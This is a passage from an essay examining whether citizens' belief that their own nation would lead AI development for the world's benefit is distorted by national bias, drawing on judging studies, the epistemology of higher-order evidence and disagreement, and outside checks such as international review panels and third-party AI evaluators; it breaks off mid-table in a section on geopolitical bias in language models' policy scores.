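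National averages can also mislead about individuals. South Korean judges in men's artistic gymnastics had an average bias of 0.71, and Dutch judges one of −0.12, but both countries had good and bad judges. The Dutch figure was low partly because two judges were unusually hard on their compatriots. Subtracting the national average from each judge's marks for compatriots would have made a fair South Korean judge's marks less accurate and corrected those two Dutch judges far too little.

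### Using a range of outside raters

Outside raters can estimate D directly. Each should rate both powers on the same scale, so that the listener can subtract one score from the other and cancel any harshness the rater applies to both. Suppose raters from seven third countries put our advantage at 9, 6, 3, 2, 1, −4 and −10. The median is 2 and the mean is 1. If the most enthusiastic ally raised its figure from 9 to 30, the mean would rise to 4, enough to make racing look worthwhile, but the median would stay at 2. Heiniger and Mercier make a similar recommendation for gymnastics, that officials drop more of the extreme marks before averaging or use the median.

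Taking the median doesn't remove bias when most raters lean the same way. The judges Posner and de Figueiredo studied favoured not only their own states but also states similar to their own in wealth and political system. Dyevre (2025), in *Decision Making on the World Court*, found that judges at the same court divide along lines similar to their home states' votes in the UN General Assembly. By contrast, *The Impartiality of International Judges* (2008) found no evidence that judges at the European Court of Human Rights systematically applied cultural or geopolitical biases. Outsiders can evidently be fair in some settings, but the listener shouldn't assume that they are.

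The sample should therefore balance loyalties by including allies of each power, countries tied to neither, and countries that one or both have harmed. Adding a fifth ally of the United States would help less than adding a first ally of China. If people with opposite loyalties prefer the same leader, loyalty is a poor explanation of their agreement. But the raters can't settle the question if the answer changes whenever one bloc is left out.

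To learn anything from the insider's judgment, the listener has to measure the insider's bias on other questions. If the listener instead treats the gap between the insider's 15 and the outsiders' median of 2 as bias and subtracts it, the result is 2 whatever the insider said. *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (2021) describes a technique that compares an expert's past estimates with values that have since become known, and uses the errors to correct new estimates. Nobody has a record of past predictions about national AI leads to check, but an insider's guesses about aid budgets or civilian deaths in both countries would provide a partial test. The test is only partial because someone can be accurate about facts and still weigh them unfairly.

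Insiders and outsiders could also judge together. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) describes the Sheffield method, in which a group of experts agrees on what a "rational impartial observer" would believe. Citizens of both rivals could try this with people from third countries, though they might imagine very different observers.

An insider's estimate can deserve more weight than an unbiased outsider's, because the outsider may know little. Suppose an outsider has no bias but a noise of 20, twice the insider's. Under the formula, the listener should give the outsider's estimate a weight of one fifth. The insider's estimate deserves a weight of one third, even though the listener has to correct it for a bias whose size is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 10. If the listener knew the exact size of the bias, they could subtract it without losing any information.

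### When the ranking survives

Often nobody can say how large a bias is, but it may be possible to say how large it would have to be to change a decision. Caldwell, Ades and colleagues (2016), in *A threshold analysis assessed the credibility of conclusions from network meta-analysis*, did this for medical advice. In one case, 25 trials of weight-loss programmes had put low-fat diets first, with low-carbohydrate diets close behind. For six of the ten comparisons between types of diet, a bias of 5 kilograms in either direction would have left low-fat diets first. For a few others, a bias of about 1 kilogram would have put low-carbohydrate diets first. Ratings of the quality of the evidence didn't predict which comparisons were sensitive, so a decision may hold despite poor evidence but be sensitive to bias in fairly good evidence when two options are close. Phillippo, Dias and colleagues (2017),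 in *Sensitivity of treatment recommendations to bias in network meta‐analysis*, developed a way to calculate directly the smallest bias that would change a recommendation.

In the worked example, our lead ranks above the rival's as long as the insider's bias is below 15. The case for racing fails sooner, once the bias exceeds 7, or 3 if the bias has a standard deviation of 10. Caldwell and colleagues say that allowing for uncertainty about the bias would have made their recommendations harder to overturn. In the worked example, it makes the case for racing easier to overturn, because it shrinks the expected advantage towards zero while the cost of racing stays at 4.

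A ranking holds under any plausible discount when the estimated advantage is larger than the largest plausible bias. If the insider had estimated 40 and the bias could not plausibly exceed 25, the expected advantage would be at least 7.5, or 5 with the same uncertainty about the bias. Racing would be justified either way. An author who says only that their own nation would be the better leader hasn't given readers enough information to tell whether the estimated advantage exceeds the largest plausible bias.

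Some historical judgments were clearly well supported despite bias. A British citizen in 1940 who thought a British victory would be better for the world than a German one was probably biased, and may have thought far too well of the British Empire. But Germany had invaded several of its neighbours and was openly persecuting Jews, and people of many nationalities, including German exiles, agreed that a British victory would be better. Outsiders agree much less about the United States and China, as their answers to Pew about regulating AI showed.

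## Whether knowing of the bias defeats the argument

Discounting an insider's judgment assumes that part of it is worth keeping. A stronger criticism is that citizens who learn about group-serving bias should set aside their opinion of their own country's goodwill altogether, and that any argument for a national AI lead based on that opinion then fails. On this view, evidence of the bias is what philosophers call a defeater, which removes a person's justification for a belief even though the belief may still be true.

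An old legal maxim holds that nobody should judge their own case. In *On Acting as Judge in One's Own (Epistemic) Case*, David Christensen (2018) points out that people can't follow it in matters of belief, because they often have to assess their own thinking. The difficulty is deciding what to do when they have evidence that they do so badly.

### Reasons to doubt one's own reasoning

In an earlier paper, *Higher-Order Evidence* (2010), Christensen imagines a medical resident who diagnoses a patient and then learns that he has been awake for 36 hours. The resident should lose some confidence in his diagnosis until he has rechecked his thinking, although he has learned nothing new about the patient. His lack of sleep is higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how reliable one's reasoning is rather than about the subject of that reasoning.

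In one of Christensen's examples, a volunteer solves a simple logic puzzle and is then told that their coffee contained a drug that makes 80 per cent of people get such puzzles wrong while feeling perfectly normal. He thinks the volunteer should become much less confident, even if they are one of the lucky 20 per cent and reasoned flawlessly. They can't argue that the drug must have failed because their answer is correct, since people under its influence say the same thing. They have to "bracket" their original reasons, or set them aside at least in part. Christensen admits this has a drawback, because the volunteer ends up doubting something their evidence proves. A friend who drank no coffee can be sure of the answer to the same puzzle.

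Upbringing can raise a similar worry. John Stuart Mill observed that the causes that make someone an Anglican in London would have made him a Buddhist or a Confucian in Peking. The philosopher G. A. Cohen was disturbed that his choice of Oxford over Harvard seemed to explain why he accepted the distinction between statements that are true by meaning alone and statements that depend on how the world is. People of his generation who studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction, while those who studied at Harvard tended to reject it, even though both groups knew the same arguments.

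Some explanations of a belief are also reasons for it. In *You just believe that because* (2010), Roger White gives the example of believing that a friend's baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen. The memory both causes the belief and supports it, whereas attending Oxford only explains Cohen's belief. In *Irrelevant Influences* (2016), Vavova calls anything that affects a belief without bearing on its truth an irrelevant influence. Every belief has such influences, so to tell which ones matter, she proposes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it. "Mistaken" here includes being unreliable or overconfident, and an independent reason is one that doesn't rely on the disputed belief or the arguments for it.

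She illustrates this with a participant in an experiment who reads some data and becomes convinced that pet therapy helps sick elderly people. The experimenters then reveal that they had shown half the participants hidden cues that made them read the data that way. The participant can't reply, "Pet therapy does work, so how lucky that I wasn't primed!" An experimenter can say the same words about herself, because she has no evidence that anyone primed her. It is merely possible that she is wrong, but fairly probable that the participant is.

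Disagreement is another source of doubt. Christensen describes two friends who have been equally reliable at splitting restaurant bills in their heads. If one gets $43 and the other $45, Christensen thinks each should become about equally confident in the two answers. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) defends a general version, the equal weight view. It says that people should give equal weight to their own conclusions and those of an epistemic peer, someone they consider as likely as themselves to be right. Without it, someone could conclude that they were the better judge just by assuming that the other person had made most of the mistakes in their disagreements.

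White argues that irrelevant influences are worrying only because they point to disagreements of this kind. Vavova replies that a bias shared by everyone would still be a problem, even if nobody disagreed. Her position matters for judgments of nations because films and newspapers from a powerful country may shape opinion of it abroad as well as at home. On her view, foreign agreement wouldn't be enough to reassure an American who had evidence of this influence.

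### The case that the bias is a defeater

Applied to an American who supports a national lead, these ideas combine into an argument:

1. Being American helps to explain this person's confidence in American goodwill, but it is not evidence of American goodwill.
2. Studies of how people judge their own country's acts give them independent reason to think that their judgment leans in its favour.
3. Equally intelligent people in China who reason in the same way tend to favour China.
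4. So the American should set aside their impression of American goodwill, and can't use it to show that the Americans are the ones who got it right.

If the premise of American goodwill rests only on Americans' own impression of their country, setting that impression aside leaves the argument for a US lead without support. Nobody needs to assume that the United States is malign or that Chinese citizens are right to reach this conclusion. A Chinese citizen who wanted China to lead for everyone's benefit would have to set aside their own impression of China for the same reasons.

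Critics sometimes go further than the evidence supports and claim that insiders would believe in their nation's goodwill whether or not it were real. Americans' opinion of their country's regard for others fell steeply between 2023 and 2026, as opinion abroad did, so their beliefs evidently respond to something. The claim fits Republicans better, because their answers have hardly changed since 2002. Unless American goodwill was that steady, those answers contain little information about it.

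Counting everyone's welfare equally does not protect an impartialist from national bias, because it only settles whose welfare matters. Someone can give a Kenyan's welfare the same weight as an American's and still be badly wrong about what the American government would do for Kenyans.

### Impartiality inside one group

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith advised people to judge their own conduct as an impartial spectator would, someone well informed with nothing at stake. He thought this was hardest in conflicts between nations, because impartial onlookers are far away and a citizen who wants approval will look for it from compatriots, who are nearby and partial.

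Smith wrote that France and England had some reason to dread each other's growing military power, but that envying each other's farms, factories and ports was beneath them, since such improvements benefit mankind. This distinction is hard to apply to AI, where the same systems might produce new medicines and new weapons. An impartialist who fears a rival's lead should still be able to say whether they fear the rival's military power or its prosperity.

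Smith also thought that "national prejudices and hatreds seldom extend beyond neighbouring nations", which would make people in distant countries good judges. The experiments partly support this, since the French-Canadian students and the Poles who took sides were neighbours of the countries they favoured. But Americans and Chinese live an ocean apart and still judge each other's motives harshly.

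The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen built on Smith in "Open and Closed Impartiality" (2002) and *The Idea of Justice* (2009), distinguishing two kinds of impartiality. Under closed impartiality, a group seeks fairness among its members and consults only them. Sen's example is John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles for their society without knowing their own place in it. Open impartiality also considers the judgments of people outside the group. *Distant voices* (Fraser 2014) explains that Sen uses Smith's spectator to bring these outsiders into moral deliberation and so guard against parochialism.

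A hundred Americans behind a veil of ignorance might forget their class, sex and region and agree on fair terms among themselves. But if they had all learned the same version of their country's history, they would still share its errors about how their government treats foreigners. Similarly, an impartialist argument for a national lead can count everyone's welfare while relying only on the judgment of people from one country.

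Philosophers dispute Sen's readings of both Rawls and Smith. *Sen on Open and Closed Impartiality* (2025) argues that Rawls's theory has plenty of room for open impartiality, but an argument for an AI lead can be closed even if his theory isn't. The dispute about Smith is more useful here. Bréban and Gilardone (2020), in *A missing touch of Adam Smith in Amartya Sen's account*, find that Sen's spectator doesn't match Smith's "man within", the judge people imagine in their own conscience, and is closer to the "man without", an outside observer. People who imagine a foreigner's view can draw only on what they already know, and Landau-Wells found that people often guess others' fears badly, so Americans who want to know how their power looks from Nairobi would do better to ask people there.

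### The origin of a belief and its truth

A defender of a national AI lead can correctly reply that explaining where a belief came from doesn't show that it is false. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin went further and, as Vavova recounts, thought that people whose upbringing led them to a well-supported belief could simply count themselves lucky.

Dworkin's answer would also allow the participant in the pet therapy experiment to ignore the experimenters' message. Vavova considers that absurd, and few people would accept the same answer from a doctor who had been awake for 36 hours. A citizen needs some reason to think they were lucky, and the reason can't be that their country really is benevolent.

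Such reasons can exist. Vavova imagines that Harvard's leading philosopher was extremely charismatic and Oxford's was a bore. Cohen could then reasonably suspect that Harvard students were more likely to have been swayed by a teacher's charisma, without assuming anything about the disputed distinction. He could even have learned about this effect in a class at Oxford. Similarly, an American might point out that the Chinese government censors the news, and it wouldn't matter that they had read about the censorship in an American newspaper.

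This gives the American a fair reason to discount Chinese citizens' opinions of China. It supports the American's own opinion less, because a person can be less misinformed than someone else and still be misinformed. The Americans in Beattie and Sherstoboeva's survey had a free press but did no better than chance on their own side's account of the war in Ukraine.

### Biased critics and knowledgeable insiders

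Foreign critics have their own grudges, interests and censors, so an insider may question whether their opinions should count. Ballantyne (2015) discusses how readily people dismiss opponents as biased. For example, the philosopher Hilary Putnam kept his political views despite disagreeing with his colleague Robert Nozick, at least partly because he thought Nozick was biased.

Showing that a critic is biased reduces the weight of the criticism but doesn't support the insider's own view, just as proving that one witness lied doesn't show that another told the truth. The insider also needs evidence of the bias beyond the disagreement itself. An American who attributes every foreign complaint to envy, and then counts those complaints as evidence that foreigners are envious, has simply assumed that the complaints were wrong. Elga warns against this reasoning in his argument for equal weight.

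Bias among foreigners does weaken the argument from disagreement between epistemic peers. A Russian official who condemns American conduct isn't a peer on that subject, and neither is an ally's defence minister who praises it. But people in third countries have different loyalties, so an insider can't dismiss all their judgments as the result of the same bias.

The reply that insiders know their own institutions better is stronger. An American is more likely than a Brazilian to know what Congress can forbid, how often courts overrule the president, and whether officials who break the law go to prison. These facts help predict how a government would behave with a powerful new technology. Foreigners who don't know them may put too much weight on one unpopular leader.

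Insiders have no such advantage in knowing what their government does to people abroad. Villagers near a foreign military base may know more about its effects than the citizens who pay for it. Neither group is the better judge of the whole subject, so under the equal weight view Americans should defer to foreigners on some parts of it and foreigners should defer to Americans on others.

Christensen's example of the volunteer suggests how to use an insider's knowledge while guarding against the insider's bias. The volunteer can't trust their own answer to the puzzle, but can show the puzzle to a friend who didn't drink the coffee. Likewise, an American can tell foreigners about a law that restricts arms exports, and the foreigners can check whether it exists and whether governments have obeyed it. They can't check an insider's feeling that Americans are decent people who would never abuse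 a lead.

### Correcting too far

Some citizens probably underrate their country, perhaps including the Democrats who rated the United States below the foreign median in 2026 and the British people who judged a compatriot more harshly than a Pole. If such people lowered their ratings further to correct for national bias, their judgments would become less accurate.

Vavova's principle allows for this, because the right correction depends on how an influence has affected people and so isn't a fixed reduction in confidence. Sometimes people can't tell how they have been affected. Citizens who feel they are judging their home country harshly may still overrate it, for example if they once admired it without reservation, since people are poor at detecting their own biases.

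The risk of overshooting is smaller among people who use a goodwill premise. Someone who thinks the government ignores foreigners is unlikely to argue that it should have more power for foreigners' sake, so the people who make that argument mostly rate the country highly. Some of them will be right, but as a group they are more likely than randomly chosen citizens to be overrating the country.

Citizens who underrate their own country may underrate its rival even more, and so still favour their own side too much. A reputation for self-criticism therefore doesn't show that someone compares the two countries fairly.

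### Choosing while in doubt

Even if an American accepts all this and no longer has an opinion about which country would lead better, the United States still has to choose a policy. If it holds back, China may take the lead, so restraint isn't neutral. People can favour restraint for biased reasons too, such as dislike of their own government, loyalty to friends who oppose it, or the pleasure of seeming above patriotism.

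Christensen discusses a case in which a psychologist tells someone that they underestimate the competence of people with certain accents, that any attempt to compensate will fail, and that they can't stop forming such opinions. Christensen suggests that this person may have to accept that they are unreliable and carry on judging. Citizens of a great power are in a similar but milder position, since they have to vote and their governments have to set policy.

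This reply shows that knowing of the bias isn't enough to decide what to do, but losing confidence in the comparison still affects the decision. Someone with no view about which country would be the better leader can't use that comparison to justify the dangers of a race. They might have other reasons to accept those dangers, such as strong evidence that the rival plans an attack, but those reasons need their own support.

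The sleepy resident would do better to ask a colleague than to trust his diagnosis or send the patient away. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, argues that in some grey cases, learning about an irrelevant influence on a belief doesn't justify giving the belief up but does give a person reason to check it. If the patient would die before a colleague arrived, the resident should act on his best guess, and a government facing an imminent attack could make the same argument. But a government pursuing a policy that will take ten years has time to ask others.

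If each power seeks a lead whenever its own citizens think their lead would be best for the world, both will usually race. A stricter rule, under which each seeks a lead only when most people in third countries agree, would give at most one of them this reason to race. But only one side might follow this rule. Americans who waited for foreign approval while China pressed ahead could lose the lead without making anyone safer, so the case for the rule depends partly on whether the rival shows similar restraint.

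### Whether the doubt spreads to everything

Irrelevant factors influence every political opinion. A critic of a national AI lead may be a Canadian academic whose friends share their views, and would probably think differently if they had grown up in a military family in Texas. If this kind of influence defeats a belief, it defeats the critic's belief as well as the supporter's.

White worries that demanding independent proof of one's reliability leads to very general scepticism. Vavova agrees, so her principle instead requires people to revise their beliefs only when they have positive evidence of error. The bare thought that upbringing shapes opinion isn't enough. Experiments in which people judged the same acts more kindly when their own country committed them are better evidence, because they show what people misjudge and in which direction.

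Schoenfield doubts that this works. In *Deferring to Doubt*, she argues that nobody can justify a principle that tells people to abandon beliefs in cases like Christensen's without also recommending scepticism about everything. If she is right, Vavova's distinction between ordinary error and global doubt lacks a satisfactory justification. People in the drugged-coffee case would still have to decide how much to trust their answer to the puzzle, though, and hardly anyone would bet heavily on it.

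General evidence about people may also be a weak reason to doubt a particular judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* gives the example of an eyewitness who identifies someone seen close up, then reads that eyewitnesses are generally overconfident. It isn't obvious how far that finding should override what the witness saw. Most citizens have weaker evidence of their own to weigh against the studies of national bias, because they have only read or heard about their government's conduct abroad. But those studies rarely concern national benevolence directly, and some found no double standard. The studies justify a substantial loss of confidence in a citizen's unaided impression, though a smaller loss than the drugged volunteer's should be.

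A related objection to Elga's equal weight view is that it would stop people from believing anything their intelligent friends dispute. Elga replies that people who disagree about a large political question usually also disagree about many connected ones. Two people who differ over abortion may also differ over what a person is and where morality comes from, so neither has to regard the other as equally likely to be right. An American and a Chinese citizen might likewise disagree about democracy, Taiwan and modern history, and each might decline to treat the other as a peer.

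This does avoid the equal weight view, but it doesn't help the insider much. National bias probably affects the connected questions too, so an American can't safely use their own opinions on Taiwan and modern history to show that the Chinese citizen is the worse judge. It also doesn't answer the experimental evidence, which would count even if no Chinese person had ever expressed a view.

Equals can disagree about the critic's own theory. *How to disagree about how to disagree* (2007), also by Elga, points out that views that recommend giving ground in disagreements can give incoherent advice when the disagreement is about how to disagree. Elga proposes exempting that one subject. Christensen told the online magazine 3:16 that he is significantly less confident in his view than he would be if all the excellent philosophers in the field accepted it, but suspects he is still more confident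 than the view permits. Critics who use these theories against a national lead should also hold their own conclusion with some modesty.

### What happens to each form of the argument

The replies work for arguments whose evidence outsiders can inspect, but not for an insider's unaided impression of national goodwill. The four cases for a lead depend on that impression to different degrees.

Knowing of the bias badly weakens the argument from character, which says "We are generous, so the world would do well under our lead." That argument usually rests on an impression formed from news, memory and affection, the kind of judgment the bias is likely to distort most. Once insiders set that impression aside, the argument has little support. They could rebuild the case from sacrifices the country had made for foreigners' benefit, as judged by people from many countries, but it would then rest on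 the country's record and would fail if that record was poor.

The bias weakens the argument from institutions but doesn't defeat it. Anyone can check whether a country holds competitive elections, has independent courts and allows newspapers to criticise the government, so the claim that such a country can correct its mistakes still stands. The claim that it would treat foreigners well is weaker, because it relies on an insider's opinion of how much fellow voters care about people who can't vote. An insider may also be too confident that the institutions would survive advanced AI.

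Knowing of the bias also weakens the argument that the rival would be worse, but how much depends on the evidence. Claims about the rival's secret ambitions are the least reliable, since people readily attribute hostile motives to an adversary. Evidence of documented repression is much more reliable, because foreign researchers and exiles can testify to it. Even then, the home country's citizens may again be too hopeful about whether its lead would help the victims.

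People often restate this argument as a choice of the lesser evil, saying that our government is bad but theirs is worse. This version drops the claim to virtue and sounds more honest, but it keeps the comparison and the bias in it. Suppose either country's lead would be worth only 20 points to the world, and a cynical insider has the bias from the earlier example, rating ours 7 too high and the rival's 5 too low. The insider then scores ours at 27 and the rival's at 15. Both scores are low, but ours is 12 points ahead when the true difference is zero.

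The restated version may be harder to correct. Someone who is unfair only to the rival, like the threatened partisans in Hughes and Stewart's survey, has no self-praise to notice and take back. They may also feel that criticising their own government has proved their fairness. The lesser-evil argument succeeds when the difference is large and people with opposing loyalties can see it, as they could in 1940.

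Knowing of the bias does not defeat most of the argument from safety. A Brazilian can assess whether a large lead would leave time for caution, or whether racing would use up that time, without having any opinion of American or Chinese goodwill.

National bias returns when someone adds that their own country would be more careful in using the time a lead provides. They can support that claim with safety laws, research spending and past decisions to delay a dangerous system, but not with their own confidence in the national character. Anyone who wants that country to keep its lead after the danger has passed also needs one of the other arguments, which the bias may have weakened.

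## What outside checks can correct

An American who can't rely on their own impression of the United States can ask other people to check it. How much this corrects the bias depends on who judges, what they know, and what they can do if the answer is unwelcome. More information and more empathy are the easiest remedies, but they leave the judgment with the biased insiders.

### Asking insiders to think harder

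Correct facts can change beliefs about facts, as Huang found when he told Chinese citizens what foreigners thought of China. Fear of a rival seems harder to change. Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, ran parallel survey experiments in the United States and China in early 2020 and mid-2023. They prompted people to consider four things that scholars expect to ease the security dilemma:

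- whether others can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones
- how much the two economies depend on each other
- nuclear weapons, which make an attack extremely dangerous for both sides
- the way each side's fear feeds the other's

None of the four prompts easily reduced people's sense of threat. The failure of the last one is the most discouraging, because that prompt nearly explains the mistake to the people making it. But a survey prompt takes only a moment, so the experiments are weak evidence about what years of contact between officials might achieve. Some of the fear may also have been justified.

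Imagining the rival's point of view can make matters worse, as Kertzer, Brutger and Quek found with their Chinese respondents. Abbe describes several studies that help explain why. In one, students in China's Zhejiang province decided how much money to send to a partner. Those who considered the partner's perspective sent more when the task was cooperative and less when it was competitive, apparently because they expected little benevolence from a competitor. In another, people who took a competitor's perspective became more willing to lie to that competitor.

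In a simulated arms race with Canadian participants, a side that took the other's perspective tended to gain more for itself. When both sides did so, they tended to have larger joint gains and more peaceful outcomes. Pairs who felt more concern for each other had fewer peaceful outcomes. An impartialist might therefore do better to learn what a rival believes than to try to sympathize with it, though this evidence comes from volunteers playing a game.

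Until 2020, the US Army taught an exercise called the "four ways of seeing" at Fort Leavenworth. Analysts wrote down how we see ourselves, how we see them, how they see us and how they see themselves. Abbe warns that the two self-descriptions often look alike, with each side believing itself benevolent and expecting the other to know it. Someone whose argument relies on their own country's goodwill could use the exercise to notice this, but an analyst who writes all four descriptions from memory is still using only one country's information.

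Abbe therefore recommends perspective seeking, which means collecting evidence about what the other side thinks and testing one's assumptions against it. She also wants the United States to slow down security decisions, train more people in foreign languages and recruit more staff from bicultural backgrounds. Her purpose is to help the United States compete, so she judges a technique by whether it helps Americans understand China. But an official could learn to predict China very well and still overrate American goodwill.

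A large lead might also undo some of this training. Abbe cites research suggesting that power makes it harder to see the perspective of people with less of it.

### A second opinion from abroad

When a government tells its citizens that a war would serve the world, they learn little, because it would probably tell them so anyway. In the 2000s, the political scientists Alexander Thompson and Erik Voeten asked why states strong enough to fight alone still seek approval from the UN Security Council. Thompson argued that because the Council's members have such varied interests, their approval is a sign that the state's aims are limited. Voeten argued that approval reflects a bargain among governments and reassures people that a powerful state is staying within limits others accept.

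Chu (2025) writes in *Social Cues* that, in theories like these, an institution's approval is informative when the institution is independent, with a diverse set of members able to block a decision, and sets a high bar for approval.

Approval is stronger evidence when it comes from a country that rarely approves bad policies, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a policy is equally likely to be good or bad for the world. A close ally would approve 90 per cent of good policies and 70 per cent of bad ones, so its approval raises the probability that the policy is good only from 50 to 56 per cent. A sceptical country would approve 40 per cent of good policies and 5 per cent of bad ones, so its approval raises the probability to 89 per cent.

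But a refusal from the sceptical body lowers the probability only to 39 per cent, because that body refuses most good policies too. Its approval is strong evidence that citizens' confidence in their government was justified, so they learn much more from an approval than from a refusal.

Approval from abroad affects public opinion. In *Let's Get a Second Opinion*, Grieco, Gelpi and colleagues (2011) used survey data and an experiment about a hypothetical American intervention in East Timor. They found that endorsement by an international institution increased support for using force among Americans who valued that institution and among those who had no confidence in the president.

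It makes sense that people who distrust the president would learn more from someone else's opinion. But Americans who trust the president are probably more likely to overrate the government's goodwill, and they may see no need for a second opinion.

Chu proposes instead that people follow the approval of countries they regard as their own group. In his experiments, NATO's endorsement increased American support for humanitarian interventions, even when the Security Council had already endorsed them. The Council's endorsement added little once NATO had given its own. British members of parliament preferred an intervention backed only by NATO to one backed only by the Council. Egyptians responded more to the Arab League's endorsement than to NATO's or the Council's.

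The UN Security Council's approval was no more persuasive than NATO's, which suggests that people weren't mainly looking for an independent judgment, since NATO's members have much more in common with the United States. NATO's approval might have signalled that allies would share the costs, but it still increased support when Chu removed its effect on people's estimates of costs and benefits. Approval from similar countries may therefore be the most persuasive kind even though it is among the least informative. A coalition of democracies like the one Amodei proposes could reassure Americans about an AI lead without giving them much evidence of how Kenyans or Indonesians would fare under it.

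Some governments also make substantial compromises or side payments to win votes in the Security Council. A compromise may improve the policy for foreigners, but a side payment wins the vote without changing the policy.

### Justifying a policy before and after

A government can ignore a second opinion. *The Preventive Use of Force* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2004) proposes giving outsiders more power over preventive wars, in which a state attacks to stop a threat that isn't yet imminent. Like the impartialist arguments for an AI lead, the proposal starts from concern for people of every nationality.

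Under Buchanan and Keohane's proposal, a state that wanted to start such a war would first have to make its case to other states and agree to let an impartial body review afterwards whether the war had been justified. The state would face penalties if it hadn't been. States that opposed a justified war would also have to answer for their decision, so that saying no would carry some risk too.

This procedure could reduce national bias in two ways. A government that has to persuade foreigners needs evidence they can examine, because they won't take its good intentions on trust. A government that expects a review also has a reason to look for its own mistakes before it acts.

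The Iraq war shows the limits of a hearing without enforcement. In February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell presented evidence to the Security Council that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The United States failed to win the Council's support for an invasion but invaded anyway with several allies, and no outside body had the power to penalise it. An American-led survey group later found no stockpiles. The Council's reluctance looks wise in hindsight, although some governments that opposed the war also suspected Iraq of having such weapons.

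A state seeking an AI lead could follow a similar procedure:

1. It presents its case before speeding up, including evidence about the rival's progress, the dangers of a race and its plans for the lead.
2. It turns its promises of goodwill into predictions with dates. For example, it might predict that within two years fifty poorer countries will be able to use its best medical AI on the same terms as its allies.
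3. A panel from third countries with differing loyalties examines the case, including secret evidence under agreed rules.
4. The panel checks the predictions on fixed dates.
5. If the state has broken its promises, it loses something that it has already placed beyond its control, such as money held in another country.

The dated predictions would probably do the most to counter group-serving bias, which is stronger when the standard is ambiguous. A citizen can always find some sense in which their country has been generous, but it's harder to claim that a prediction of access for fifty countries came true when only twelve have it.

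A decisive lead would make penalties harder to arrange than they are after a war. Suppose the state could gain 40 units by breaking its promises, and other countries could impose a loss of 100 in the first year, 60 in the third and 10 in the fifth. A review could still deter it in the third year but not in the fifth. Reviews would therefore have to begin well before anyone knew how the lead would turn out.

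If the panel were the Security Council, China and the United States could each veto the other's case, because both are permanent members. Chu recounts that NATO intervened in Kosovo in 1999 without the Council's authorisation, and that much of the international community called the intervention illegal but legitimate. In a later paper, *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, Buchanan and Keohane considered ways to supplement the Council. But a state that can choose another body after a refusal will choose one full of its allies, so it should have to name that body before making its case.

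Waiting for an outside check can also do harm. Kofi Annan, then Secretary-General of the UN, asked whether countries willing to defend the Tutsi in Rwanda should have stood aside if the UN Security Council hadn't authorised them promptly. A government that thought it was two months ahead in AI couldn't stop work for a year-long review and expect to keep its lead while its rival kept working. It could continue its existing work during the review and delay only the steps that would be hardest to reverse, but it might still lose the lead.

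The outsiders on the panel would have interests of their own. One country might trade its support for cheap access to AI, and another might want the two powers to stay evenly matched so that both keep seeking its support. Balancing the panel's loyalties reduces the first problem more than the second, since third countries may all benefit when the two powers compete for their support.

A fair procedure could also make something nobody should do look respectable. *Governing the Preventive Use of Force* (2005) raises a moral objection to Buchanan and Keohane's claim that preventive force is sometimes justified. Tegmark's objection to the entente strategy raises the same problem for AI, so the panel would need the power to reject both contenders.

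A government confident of its own goodwill should expect to pass an outside review, so it has less reason to refuse one than a government with something to hide. Refusing would still be only weak evidence of bad intentions, because a well-meaning government can have real concerns about secrecy and delay.

### Promises that hold without goodwill

Other countries don't need to know whether a leading state is benevolent if it can't afford to break its promises. In the earlier formula, a leader shares AI's benefits if its return from others (s) and its concern for foreigners' gain (wb) together outweigh the cost at home (c). A penalty of p for refusing to share changes the condition to

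s + p + wb > c.

Even if the leader needs nothing from others (s = 0) and cares nothing for them (w = 0), it will share as long as p is greater than c. But it is hard to find someone who can still impose p once the state has its lead.

The United States faced a version of this problem in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. Its Baruch Plan would have put atomic energy under the control of an international authority, and the United States would have given up its bombs once inspections were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Each side was asking the other to trust it in the meantime, and the negotiations failed.

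A state could make its promises about AI harder to break by delivering some of the benefits early. Once a hospital in Nairobi runs a capable medical model on its own computers, it can keep using the model without depending on American generosity. But the model would gradually fall behind newer ones, and giving away more general systems could help people who want to misuse them.

Sharing control would protect foreigners from one government's unilateral use of AI as well as from its stinginess. Officials from several countries could each hold part of the access key to the most powerful systems, so that no government could run them alone. The government with the computers on its territory might still seize them and rebuild the access system. Putting some of the computers in third countries would make that harder, though the host governments could then seize the ones on their territory.

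These arrangements might help hold the United States to the noninterference Aschenbrenner wants it to guarantee, or hold a coalition to sharing the benefits as Amodei wants. They would also make the argument depend less on assuming goodwill. But if the same commitments could bind China just as firmly, an impartialist would have less reason to insist on an American lead. Someone who thinks only the United States would keep such promises is again relying on a judgment about its character or institutions.

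### Evaluators outside the company

In September 2026, American AI companies promised to accept more outside scrutiny. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding third-party evaluators in the company, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman had promised the same for OpenAI. Later that month, six American companies signed a voluntary White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press.

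The evaluators and auditors would be outside the company, but nothing in these accounts requires them to be outside the United States. President Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord, so that role would be American as well. Americans would probably not be reassured about a Chinese company's intentions toward them if its auditors were all Chinese and answered to an official chosen by Xi Jinping.

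Domestic evaluators can still be useful because they have less reason than the company they test to hide a dangerous result, and their findings could give foreigners better evidence about whether American developers are careful. That evidence would support the argument from safety more than the argument from national character.

Some evaluators come from abroad. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested American models before release. But Britain is a close American ally, and people from allied countries have shown some of the same partiality as insiders. An evaluator from Brazil or Indonesia would add more variety.

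Even a neutral evaluator inside a company would examine its models and safety controls, which are poor evidence of how the American government would treat foreigners. To check the goodwill premise, outsiders would need to know how the armed forces and intelligence services use AI and why officials deny it to some countries. Companies have little power to open those records, so the government itself would have to commit to opening them.

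### Language models as judges

A language model might seem a good judge between nations because it has no nationality. In *Geopolitical alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked four models to score two policies from 0 to 100, a shared digital customs system and a shared system for reporting cyberattacks. The descriptions differed only in which power supported the policy. The table shows the average scores.

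| Model | United States | European Union | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.5 | 78.6 | 66.6 | 63.2 |
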